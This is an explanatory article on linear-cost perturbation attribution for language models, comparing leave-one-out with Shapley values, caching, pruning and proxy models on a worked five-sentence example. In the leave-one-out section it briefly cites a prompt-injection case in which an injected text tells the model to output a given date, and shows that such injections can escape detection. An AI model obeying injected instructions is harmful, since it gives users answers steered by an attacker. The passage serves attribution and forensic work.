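# Linear-cost attribution for large language models: explaining an output with a number of queries proportional to the input units

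## Input units, model queries and what an explanation costs

Input attribution is a group of techniques for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to what a machine-learning model produced from it. A large language model takes in text and generates more text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For such models the techniques fall into two main families. Gradient-based methods differentiate the output with respect to the input, so they need access to the inside of the network. Perturbation-based methods only need to run it. They remove input elements or add noise to them and measure what happens to the prediction, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). If the prediction does not move, they conclude that the element had no influence. (That conclusion is shakier than it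 sounds, since a document can state the same fact twice.)

Each measurement requires another run of the model, and the number of possible measurements grows very quickly with the number of parts in the input. Linear-cost methods cap the number of runs at a fixed multiple of the number of parts.

Typically, a user gives a model a document and a question, then wants to know which sentences of the document produced the answer. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem context attribution and distinguishes two kinds. Corroborative attribution identifies sentences that support the answer, while contributive attribution identifies sentences that caused the model to generate it. For example, a model may misread a sentence and give a wrong answer that no sentence supports. The user would want to see the sentence it misread, which is a matter of contributive attribution.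 Perturbation measures this kind. If the model ignored the document and answered from its training, removing sentences should change little and every sentence should score near zero.

### Units, perturbations and the value function

A unit is a part of the input that receives one score, and d is the number of units. For the user with the document, sentences are the obvious choice, but a unit can be as small as a token or as large as a whole retrieved document. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates a problem with small units using the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Changing "Palm" alone leaves a city that does not exist in Florida, and the model may react to it in unexpected ways. Captum, the open-source library described in the paper, therefore lets users define the units and combine related ones, such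 as city and state, into a single unit.

Some text should not receive a score. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) use a parser to split the input into sentences, phrases and words. They do not score punctuation, prompt templates, system prompts or, in question answering, the question. This text stays in place in every run.

A perturbation is a version of the input in which some units are missing or replaced, and a query is one run of the explained model on one such version. Write S for the set of units that remain. The value function v(S) assigns a number to the model's behaviour when only the units in S remain. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds that three choices determine each of 26 existing explanation methods: how the method removes features, what model behaviour it looks at, and how it summarises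 each feature's influence. The first two choices fix v. The third turns values of v into attribution scores, one per unit. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) presents the same framework and stresses that every removal-based explanation rests on such a set function. Two methods with the same v can therefore give different scores, because they query different sets S or combine the results differently. Most differences among linear-cost methods arise this way.

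Removing a sentence can mean dropping it, masking it or rewriting it, and each tests the model on a different input. Dropping it shortens the document, masking it leaves an unreadable placeholder, and rewriting it changes what the document claims.

In practice, there are many ways to hide an input unit from the model. *COFT* (2026), a method for fairer decoding, masks a span of k tokens with k copies of a placeholder, because deleting the span would alter the syntax and shift the positions of later tokens. One baseline in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and another fills the gap with words that a second language model predicts. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and blocks the model's attention to the chosen token.

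None of these ways of removing a unit is neutral. Inputs with blanked-out features are often unlike anything the model saw in training, and *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes how this can skew predictions even when the relevant features are still there. Models may also react to any edit, including one that preserves the meaning. *Compared to What?* (2026) concludes that a change in output is evidence about the edited content only if it exceeds the change a harmless edit produces. Small attribution scores are therefore suspect, but this doesn't settle which kind of removal to use. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried filling gaps with words from the language model BERT and found no measurable benefit over an empty string, so they drop the unit, as do Cohen-Wang and colleagues.

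### How a text answer becomes a number

The value function has to return a number, but the model returns text. A scalarizer is a function that converts the model's output to a number. The available scalarizers depend on how much of that output the user can see.

Suppose the user can read the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Then no new text is necessary. The user keeps the original answer, places it after the perturbed input, and reads off how probable the model finds it there. For an original answer yᵒ of ℓ tokens and a perturbed input x, Monteiro Paes and colleagues average over the tokens of the answer:

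S(x; yᵒ, f) = (1/ℓ) · Σₜ log p(yᵒₜ | yᵒ₍<t₎, x; f), with t running from 1 to ℓ.

Here S is the scalarizer, not the set of remaining units, f is the model, and yᵒ₍<t₎ is the answer's tokens before position t. One pass over the input and the answer gives all ℓ terms. With one of their models, Granite-3.3, they set the maximum number of new tokens to zero and requested only the log probabilities of the supplied text.

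They average log probabilities because the average corrects for the length of the answer and because log probabilities tend to respond more linearly to the input than probabilities do. Miglani and colleagues use the sum instead. Within a single explanation, both versions rank the units the same way, since the answer length ℓ is the same in every query and the scores differ only by a constant factor. The choice matters when comparing scores across answers of different lengths.

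The same measure works for part of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explain a chosen statement by scoring only its tokens, keeping the preceding part of the response unchanged. The measure also works when the input is the model's own reasoning. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) evaluates attributions by removing earlier units of a chain of thought and computing the drop in log probability of a later one.

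When the earlier answer is left in place, its tokens are also input to the next prediction, and they can carry much of the information. Nguyen (2026) measured this in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, using a gradient-based method on 120 short questions. When the model's own generated tokens were eligible for scores, they received 29% of the total attribution, and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading such an attribution map as an explanation in terms of the prompt. The user with the document can avoid this by scoring only the document's sentences, keeping in mind that each score describes a sentence's influence given the answer so far.

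Many commercial services do not allow this kind of scoring. The log-probability option in OpenAI's *using logprobs* returns values for the tokens the model has just generated. Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* describes the same option for Gemini, plus 1 to 20 alternatives at each step. This is not enough to score the original answer after a perturbation. If the perturbation removes the key sentence, the original answer's tokens may be too improbable to appear in the top 20, and after the first token where the new output differs, the returned values no longer score the original answer. Access may also be shrinking. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports getting no log probabilities from these models, though this is one user's experience, not a statement by Google.

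With text-only access the model has to generate a new answer y for each perturbed input, and the scalarizer compares y with the original yᵒ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider several ways of doing so:

- Embedding similarity turns each answer into a vector and takes the cosine of the angle between the two.
- BERTScore does this at the level of tokens, matching the tokens of one answer to those of the other by the similarity of their vectors in context.
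- BARTScore takes a second, smaller language model and computes how probable that model finds yᵒ when it has y as input.
- An entailment scalarizer uses a model trained on logical inference and takes the log-odds that yᵒ implies y, optionally in both directions.

The paper illustrates the idea with a short passage about Beyoncé and the question of where she was born. If the passage includes "Born and raised in Houston", the model answers that she was born and raised in Houston, and the scalarizer returns 1.0. Without "and raised", the answer becomes "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. With only the opening sentence about her profession, the model replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

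Rescoring the old answer and generating a new one measure different things, and Nguyen treats them as answers to different questions. Suppose a one-token answer falls from a probability of 0.9 to 0.6 after a removal. The log probability drops by 0.41, but a model that always picks the most probable token still writes the same answer, so any comparison of the two texts shows no change. If the model instead paraphrases its answer after a removal, the old wording becomes improbable, but the meaning and therefore the similarity score hardly change. Generation can also add noise. If the model samples its tokens at random, the output and the explanation can change with the random seed, a problem that Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) raise in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*. Always choosing the most probable token, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues did, removes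 most of that noise.

### Counting the cost

The cost model is a product:

total cost = number of queries × cost of one query.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that the time and memory an explanation takes depend mainly on the number of model runs. The text-only scalarizers add a little because they run their own models, but the largest of these in their experiments had 1.5 billion parameters. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces both the number of runs and the computation per run, the latter by using a smaller substitute model or by reusing computation that successive runs share (caching).

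Keeping the number of queries linear in d does not keep the computation linear in the length of the text. Take a text of n tokens in units of c tokens each, so that d = n/c, and remove each unit once. Every query still processes the other n − c tokens. The total is

(n/c) · (n − c) = n²/c − n tokens,

which grows with the square of n. The table works this out for one query per unit, with one token per word, 20 words per sentence, no caching, and the question and answer left out of the count.

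| Length of text | Queries, word units | Tokens processed | Queries, sentence units | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 words | 1,000 | 999,000 | 50 | 49,000 |
| 2,000 words | 2,000 | 3,998,000 | 100 | 198,000 |
| 10,000 words | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 500 | 4,990,000 |

Doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of tokens in both columns. Using sentences instead of words as units cuts the token count by a factor of about 20, but it still grows with the square of the text's length. Only a fixed number of units would make that growth linear. A document cut into ten blocks, for example, needs ten queries and about 9n tokens, however long it is. Token counts also understate the computation, because the attention mechanism in these models relates each position to all the earlier ones. The computation for attention grows with the square of the length within a single query,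 and so with the cube for a word-by-word explanation.

### The five-sentence example

A small invented example lets us compare methods on the same numbers. The question is "In what year did the Corrie Bridge open?", the model answers "1932", and the document has five sentences.

| Sentence | Text | Effect on the answer "1932" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Corrie Bridge is an early concrete arch. | adds 1 |
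| 2 | It opened in 1932. | adds 4, unless 5 has already done so |
| 3 | Construction began in 1929. | adds 3, but only together with 4 |
| 4 | It took three years, and traffic crossed at once. | adds 3, but only together with 3 |
| 5 | A plaque on the east pier reads "Opened 1932". | adds 4, unless 2 has already done so |

As a formula, with each bracket equal to 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

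v(S) = 1·[S contains 1] + 4·[S contains 2 or 5] + 3·[S contains both 3 and 4].

Each value is the increase in the log probability of the whole answer over its level with no document, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). An empty S has value 0 and the full document has value 8. An increase of 8 nats multiplies the probability by e⁸, or roughly 3,000, so a model that gave "1932" a probability of 0.0003 from the question alone would give it about 0.89 with all five sentences present.

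Sentence 1 adds the same amount whichever other sentences are present. The other four form two interactions, in which the effect of several units together differs from the sum of their separate effects. Sentences 2 and 5 are redundant, because each has value 4 alone and the two together still have value 4. Sentences 3 and 4 are jointly necessary. Each has value 0 alone, but the pair has value 3, because a starting year and a duration give a date only in combination. Sentences 3 and 4 are adjacent, but 2 and 5 have two sentences between them, so a method that only removes close neighbours together will never remove 2 and 5 at the same time.

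Five sentences give 2⁵ = 32 sets S, few enough to query them all. One document that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use, about the weather in Antarctica, has 98 sentences and so about 3 × 10²⁹ sets. The Shapley value depends on all of these sets, because it averages a unit's contribution over every order of adding the units.

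## Why exact Shapley values need exponentially many queries

Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 for a problem in game theory: some players earn a sum together and have to divide it according to what each contributed. In attribution the units take the place of the players, and v(S) is what the set S earns. The score of unit i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

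where |S| is the number of units in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S, the change in v when i joins S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the units of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange S ahead of i, (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the remaining units behind it, and d! orders in total. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, write the same formula as two nested averages, first over all sets of one size and then over the d possible sizes. Each size therefore has a total weight of 1/d, split equally among its sets. With five units, the empty set has a weight of 1/5, and each of the six sets of size two has a weight of 1/30.

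A unit needs to be tested together with other units because its effect can depend on them. For example, a model classifies the film review "It is not heartwarming or entertaining. It just sucks." as negative. The word "not" has almost no sentiment alone, so querying the model with only that word gives a value near zero. Its effect appears only when "heartwarming" or "entertaining" is also present.

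### The axioms

People put up with this formula because no other one has all of the following properties:

- Efficiency: the scores sum to the total effect, v(all units) − v(no units).
- Symmetry: two units that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- Null player: a unit that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each score is the sum of the scores under the two.

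The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so by additivity, a sentence's score for the whole answer is the sum of its scores for the separate tokens.

Shapley's own list, given in Sobolev's encyclopedia entry *Shapley value*, has only three axioms because its efficiency axiom implies the null player axiom. For any set T that contains every unit that influences v, the scores within T must sum to v(T). Adding a unit without influence to T doesn't change v(T), so that unit's score must be zero.

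Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended the result to explanation methods that approximate a model by a sum of one term per input feature. They require local accuracy (the terms add up to the model's output), missingness (a feature absent from the original input gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. Only the Shapley values meet all three conditions, so any other method in the class must violate local accuracy or consistency.

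The names of the axioms vary between papers. Chen and colleagues use "additivity" for what most others call efficiency, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) states missingness in the form of the null-player axiom.

The axioms determine how to divide an effect among the units, but they don't help with choosing v. If the model handles the remaining text poorly when sentences are dropped, the Shapley values also include the effect of that poor handling.

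### Exact scores for the five sentences

The axioms also give a quick way to compute the scores. Take a value function that equals 1 when S contains every unit of some set T, and 0 otherwise. The units outside T are null players, so they score 0. The units in T are interchangeable, so they share the 1 equally, 1/|T| each. Every value function is a constant plus a weighted sum of such functions, so by additivity a unit's score is the same weighted sum of its shares.

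For the five-sentence example, "2 or 5" has to become a sum of blocks. Counting 4 for sentence 2 and 4 for sentence 5 gives 8 when both are present, which is 4 too many, so

v(S) = 1·[1] + 4·[2] + 4·[5] − 4·[2 and 5] + 3·[3 and 4].

Sentence 1 gets 1. Sentence 2 gets 4 minus half of 4, which is 2, and sentence 5 gets the same. Sentences 3 and 4 get half of 3 each. The exact Shapley values are therefore

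(1, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 2),

and they sum to 8, the value of the full document.

The original formula gives the same result with more work. Sentence 2 adds 4 to a set without sentence 5 and nothing to a set with it:

| Size of S | Sets without sentence 2 | Of these, without sentence 5 | Weight of each set | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1/20 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1/30 | 0.4 |
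| 3 | 4 | 1 | 1/20 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 0 |

The last column sums to 2. The table covers 16 sets, and each requires a value with sentence 2 and a value without it, so one score requires 32 values.

Even when calculated exactly, with all 32 queries, the five Shapley values do not show how the sentences interact. A document whose sentences independently added 1, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 2 would have the same values, although it would contain no redundancy and no joint necessity.

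### No shortcut for an arbitrary black box

If we know nothing about the model in advance, we can't compute exact Shapley values while skipping most of the 2ᵈ sets, however cleverly we choose the queries.

The proof starts by collecting the terms of the formula by set, as Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues (2023) do in *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions*. Each set T then appears exactly once in the score of unit i, and its value has a nonzero coefficient: (|T| − 1)!(d − |T|)!/d! if T contains i, and −|T|!(d − |T| − 1)!/d! if it does not.

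Suppose an algorithm returns its scores after querying every set except T. A second model could have the same values on all the other sets and a value 1 higher on T. The algorithm would get the same answers from both models and return the same scores. But the true scores differ, so it must be wrong about at least one model. *Local Shapley* (2026), a paper on scoring training data, uses the same construction for a related lower bound. Its bound holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries and chooses each query based on earlier answers, because none of those answers depends on the missing value.

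In the five-sentence example, suppose we query 31 sets and skip {1, 3}. The formula for v gives this set a value of 1, but a real model could return 2, perhaps because sentences 1 and 3 together resemble a passage in its training data. The scores of sentences 1 and 3 would then each rise by 1/20 and the other three would each fall by 1/30, giving about (1.05, 1.97, 1.55, 1.47, 1.97). These still sum to 8, so checking the total would not reveal the error.

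Computing the score for sentence 2 alone still takes all 32 queries, because the score depends on all 32 values. The total effect takes only two queries, one with the full document and one with none of it. The other 30 are needed to divide that total among the sentences.

Kolpaczki and colleagues note that in game theory the empty set is worth zero by definition, which leaves 2ᵈ − 1 values to find. This saving doesn't apply to language models, because an empty prompt is still a valid input and produces an output, as Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP*. They query the empty prompt and use its value as the baseline.

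The proof rules out exact scores but not useful approximations. With 100 units, a set of 50 enters the score of each of its members with a weight of about 2 × 10⁻³¹. Skipping that set has little effect unless v is extremely large there, and random estimates of Shapley values rely on this. But an algorithm that skips sets cannot in general guarantee relative accuracy, say within 10% of the true score. If v is zero everywhere except on one set, an algorithm that misses this set receives only zeros and has no basis for any other answer, even though the true scores are small but nonzero. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, add that estimating Shapley values with this kind of guarantee is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

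### How fast the count grows

A naive program makes more queries than there are distinct sets, because each set appears once in every unit's formula. In their study of language models, Naudot and colleagues compare a version that queries the model again for every term with one that stores each answer and reuses it. The first version needs d · 2ᵈ queries and the second needs 2ᵈ. For the five sentences, the first makes 160 queries and the second makes 32.

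Storing answers also preserves efficiency, the property that the scores sum to the total effect, when the model samples its output at random. Each intermediate set appears with plus signs in some units' formulas and minus signs in others, and the scores sum to the total effect only because these terms cancel. If the model gives a different answer each time, they don't cancel exactly. However, Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that storage may make the model seem less random to users than it is.

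They timed both versions on prompts listing a patient's symptoms, with 4 to 10 symptoms as the units and GPT-4.1 mini as the model. The running time of both grew exponentially even over this short range. At one second a query, with stored answers, the arithmetic looks like this:

| Units, d | Sets, 2ᵈ | Time to query every set | Time at ten queries per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 seconds | 50 seconds |
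| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 34 years | 5 minutes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years | 6 minutes 40 seconds |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years | 17 minutes |

For five units, the exact calculation needs fewer queries. Beyond that it quickly becomes infeasible, and more hardware barely helps. A user who can run 1,000 queries at once can handle only ten more units in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is about 1,000. The calculation would then take 34 years at d = 40 instead of at d = 30.

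LIME, which fits a linear model to randomly perturbed inputs, takes thousands of samples by default in its usual implementation, but this number does not grow with d. At one second per query, a budget of 5,000 queries takes 83 minutes whether the input has 10 units or 100, which may be too slow for someone waiting for an explanation. That budget is nearly five times the number of possible sets for 10 units, and it allows 50 queries per unit for 100. The user can lower it and accept a noisier estimate, whereas an exact calculation for a black box does not allow fewer queries.

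### Value functions of known structure

The impossibility proof depends on being able to change v on one set without changing it elsewhere. If we know something about v that rules this out, the proof no longer applies.

Additive functions are the simplest case. If every unit contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others, d + 1 queries are enough to find all the amounts, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee compute the scores of a linear model directly from its coefficients when the features are independent. For functions that return the largest of their inputs, such as a prediction that depends only on the strongest piece of evidence, they sort the inputs, which reduces the computing time for M inputs from the order of M · 2ᴹ to the order of M². Musco and Witter mention decision trees as another case with faster exact methods.

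Exact Shapley values can be hard to compute even when v is fully known rather than a black box. *The Impact of Negation on the Complexity of the Shapley Value* (2019) studies Shapley values for the facts in a database, where v depends on whether the answer to a fixed question is yes, given the facts that remain. For one of its example questions, the values can be computed in polynomial time. For another, computing them is as hard as a class of counting problems for which no polynomial-time method is known.

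For text, a more natural assumption limits how many units can interact. Suppose that no building block involves more than k units, a property called k-additivity. Querying every set of up to k units then determines all the weights. A single unit's weight is its value minus that of the empty set, a pair's weight is whatever its value exceeds the smaller blocks by, and so on up to size k. The number of queries is

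1 + d + d(d − 1)/2 + … + C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k units from d. For a fixed k this grows like dᵏ, which is polynomial in d.

The five-sentence example has k = 2, so 16 queries are enough: the empty set, five single sentences and ten pairs. For the 98-sentence document about Antarctica, k = 2 needs 4,852 queries, which take 81 minutes at one second each, and k = 3 needs 156,948, which take nearly two days. Both counts are far below the 3 × 10²⁹ queries needed to cover every subset, but they still grow faster than linearly with the number of sentences.

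With k = 2 there is a cheaper route for a user who wants the scores and not the individual interactions. Write N for the set of all units. A unit added first contributes only its own weight, while a unit added last contributes its own weight plus the weights of all its pairs. The Shapley value includes half of each pair, so it lies exactly midway:

φᵢ = ½ · [v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(N) − v(N without i)].

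Sentence 2 adds 4 to an empty document and 0 to the other four sentences, for an average of 2. Sentence 3 adds 0 to an empty document and 3 to the other four sentences, for an average of 1.5. For d input units, the method takes 2d + 2 queries, which is 12 for the example and 198 for the Antarctica document.

However, the formula fails when three units interact. If an answer requires three sentences together and is worth 3, each sentence deserves 1, but the formula gives each 1.5, the midpoint of 0 and 3. A model that combines four facts from a document could easily have interactions of this size. A user also can't verify the assumption with few queries, because a change to v on one large unqueried set would break it without changing v on any other set. A method that uses a linear number of queries must therefore rely on an assumption like this one or accept some error in the scores. The simplest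 such method keeps only the second half of the formula, the effect of removing each unit from the full document.

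## Leave-one-out: one query per unit

Leave-one-out (LOO) scores a unit by the drop in value when that unit alone is missing:

scoreᵢ = v(N) − v(N without i).

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the model on the full document and record v(N).
2. For each unit i, delete i, keep everything else, run the model again and record the new value.
3. Subtract each new value from v(N).

For d units this takes d queries plus the original, so 6 for the five sentences and 99 for the document about Antarctica. The original often needs no extra query, because the model computes the log probability of its answer while writing it. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that the other d queries become impractical when every token of a long prompt is a unit, and they estimate the scores with fewer runs. Units can also be steps in an AI agent's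 work. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same subtraction to earlier steps to find which led to a particular action.

In an early version, *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) erased one dimension of a word vector, one hidden unit of the network or one whole word, and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. On sentences from film reviews, "masterpiece" got the highest score in two of the three networks. Some words got negative scores because the network did better without them, such as "bonehead" in the very positive review "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". When the method explains a language model's own answer, there is no correct label, so a negative score means only that the unit made that answer, which may be wrong, less likely.

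### Scores for the five sentences

The full document has value 8. Removing one sentence at a time gives:

| Sentence removed | Value of the rest | LOO score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 | 0 | 2 |

The LOO scores are (1, 0, 3, 3, 0). Sentences 2 and 5, which state the answer outright, each score 0 because either one still provides the 4 when the other is removed. Sentences 3 and 4 each score 3 because removing either one loses the pair's whole contribution. The scores therefore leave out the 4 from the redundant pair and count the 3 from the other pair twice, so they sum to 8 − 4 + 3 = 7, which is close to 8 only because the two errors happen to nearly cancel.

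Removing a unit eliminates every building block from the previous section that contains it, so its LOO score is the sum of the full weights of those blocks. The Shapley value first divides each weight by the number of units in the block. For sentence 2, LOO gives 4 − 4 = 0 and the Shapley value gives 4 − 4/2 = 2. If three sentences are worth 3 only when all three are present, LOO gives each of them 3, for a total of 9. If a document has three copies of a fact, each copy gets 0, and removing two of them still changes nothing.

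When there are no interactions, every block contains a single unit and the two methods agree exactly. Individual scores can also agree when interactions cancel out. For example, a sentence gets the same score from both methods if it forms a jointly necessary pair with one neighbour and an equally strong redundant pair with another.

### Why a score of zero can be right

These scores are defensible because LOO measures the effect of removing one unit, and removing sentence 2 changes nothing. An editor shortening the document could safely cut it. Sentence 2's Shapley value is an average over 16 sets, most of them fragments that nobody would give to a model. Each LOO score comes from two runs on complete or nearly complete documents, and anyone can check it by repeating them.

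Leave-one-out scores can mislead when they are combined. Cutting both sentences that scored zero lowers the log probability by 4 nats, and the probability of "1932" falls from about 0.89 to under 0.02. A score of zero also doesn't mean that the model did not use the text, which matters most when someone is looking for the cause of a bad output. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the release date of a television season. One text in the context gives the date, and another is an injected instruction telling the model to output that same date. Removing either text alone barely lowers the probability of the answer, so the injected instruction gets a low score.

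Real documents often repeat facts. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) tested models that read images of document pages, covering the lines that contained the answer with grey boxes. When another page contained a copy of the fact, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct after the annotated passage was covered, but only 20–53% did after every copy was covered. For 41–56% of these questions, testing the one passage alone would have made it look unnecessary, even though removing all the copies changed the answer.

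The model's memory can hold another copy of the information in the document, and no perturbation of the document removes that copy. *Cited but Unused* (2026) makes the more general point that when evidence is redundant, the model can produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from training, whichever source it actually used. In that paper's tests, LOO identified where claims came from only somewhat better than chance.

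I would be especially careful with rules that turn low scores into claims about memory.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts LOO by setting negative scores to zero, dividing the rest by their sum and comparing each share with an equal split. It treats units below the equal split as covered mainly by the model's own knowledge. In the example, the shares of the five sentences are 1/7, 0, 3/7, 3/7 and 0, and the equal split is 1/5. By this rule, the model already knew what sentences 2 and 5 say, but without the document it gives "1932" a probability of only 0.0003.

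*AttriBoT* recommends removing duplicates from the input before computing LOO scores. If the user drops sentence 5 from the example, sentence 2's score rises from 0 to 4. But a program that looks for identical text would keep both sentences, because their wording differs. Another option is to remove units in pairs. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* has a variant that doubles the number of queries and uses the extra ones to remove random pairs. 98 sentences form 4,753 pairs, so 98 extra queries have about a 2% chance of including any particular redundant pair.

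### Reusing the text before the gap

The d queries share most of their text, so a program can avoid processing some of it again. Each layer of a transformer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value (unrelated to the value function v). The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the information they take from it. A token cannot attend to later tokens, so its key and value do not depend on them. Deleting sentence i therefore leaves the keys and values of sentences 1 to i − 1 unchanged. The program stores them during the first run and reuses them, which is known as key-value caching.

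After deleting a sentence, we must recompute the stored vectors of all later tokens. Those tokens attended to the sentence in the original run, so their vectors still contain information from it.

Suppose all units have the same length. Without caching, each query processes d − 1 units, which makes d(d − 1) in total. With caching, the query that removes unit i processes only the d − i units after it. The total is

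(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 1 + 0 = d(d − 1)/2,

or half as much. For the five sentences this means 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 10 sentences instead of 20. The total still grows with the square of d.

The saving depends heavily on where the unit is. Removing the first sentence means recomputing everything after any initial instructions, while removing the last leaves only the question and answer to process. Removing a unit in the middle saves about half the computation. Putting the question before the document would leave less to recompute, but the scores would then explain a different prompt.

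*AttriBoT* measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times instead of 2. Part of the gap is probably due to the question and answer, which its derivation leaves out. They come after the document in its prompts, so every query has to process them. For very long texts, caching also saves less than half of the attention computation. This computation grows with the square of the length, so reusing the first half of a text saves only a quarter of it, and the average saving over all positions is a third. Apart from small rounding errors, caching does not change the scores.

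### What cached queries cost in 2026

Users of a commercial model can pay for prompt caching, a version of key-value caching that the provider manages. The provider stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt begins with the same text. For one older model listed in Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, a million input tokens cost $15 normally, $18.75 when the provider stores them and $1.50 when it reads them back.

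The discount appears to be the same in 2026. Kalyna, in *Claude Prompt Caching*, puts it at 90%. Claude Skills Guide's *How Claude Cache Reads Cost $0.50 (2026)*, an unofficial page without a named author, lists Claude Opus 4.7 at $5.00 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.50 per million cached ones. At these prices, single queries on a document of 500 sentences with 20 tokens each would cost:

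| Sentence removed | Cached tokens | New tokens | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 9,980 | $0.050 |
| 250th | 4,980 | 5,000 | $0.027 |
| 500th | 9,980 | 0 | $0.005 |

All 500 queries would cost about $13.70 instead of $24.95, plus a few cents to store the document. The 90% discount on cached text saves only 45% on the whole explanation because, on average, half of the document comes before the removed unit.

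Getting the full saving takes some planning. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a prompt can have up to four breakpoints, each marking the end of a stored section. If the user stores four evenly spaced prefixes and then sends all the queries at once, each query can reuse 40% of the document on average, and the saving drops to 36%. Sending the queries in document order should save more, because with a breakpoint just before each gap, each query can reuse the prefix stored by the previous one and add one sentence to it.

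A cached prefix must also be at least 1,024 tokens long for several of the models on Anthropic's page, and 2,048 for the smaller Haiku models. The HotpotQA questions in *AttriBoT* average 1,249 tokens, so with the 1,024-token minimum, caching would help only with removals in roughly the last fifth of a text of average length.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that services of this kind typically do not let users score a fixed answer. The model then has to generate new answers, and the cache discount does not apply to them.

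### Scoring groups before their members

*AttriBoT*'s second way to save computation is to remove whole paragraphs first. The program then keeps the highest-scoring paragraphs, joins them into a shorter document and removes their sentences one at a time. If it keeps two paragraphs from a text with 50 sentences in ten paragraphs, it makes 10 queries on nearly the full text and 10 on a fifth of it. By the paper's formula, this takes about 4.5 times less computation than removing all 50 sentences individually.

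The method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Interactions within a paragraph can still break the assumption. If sentences 3 and 4 of the example form a paragraph, the paragraph's score is 3, while the sentences' separate scores sum to 6.

Shortening the document can also change the scores of the sentences that remain. Suppose the paragraphs are sentences 1 and 2, sentences 3 and 4, and sentence 5 alone, with scores of 1, 3 and 0. A program that keeps two paragraphs drops sentence 5, which is the copy of sentence 2. Sentence 2 then scores 4 instead of 0. This is an error as an approximation of LOO on the full document, but a user looking for the source of the answer may well prefer it.

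### Using a smaller model

Each query also takes less computation if a smaller model, called a proxy, runs it. The large model writes the answer, and the proxy computes how probable that answer is with each unit missing. The proxy doesn't have to be able to write the answer. Computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces the computation per query by a factor of almost nine. On HotpotQA, the sentence scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the correlation was 0.88.

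In *AttriBoT*, the rankings were somewhat less accurate when the proxy for the large Llama model came from a different model family (Mistral 7B or Qwen 2.5 7B). This matters for commercial models, whose families may not include a small model that the user can run. Within a family, accuracy also fell as the proxy got smaller.

In the bridge example, a small proxy model that cannot add three years to 1929 would have no use for sentences 3 and 4, so its LOO scores would be (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 0, 3, 3, 0). It would still answer "1932" because sentence 2 gives that year, so the failure could go unnoticed.

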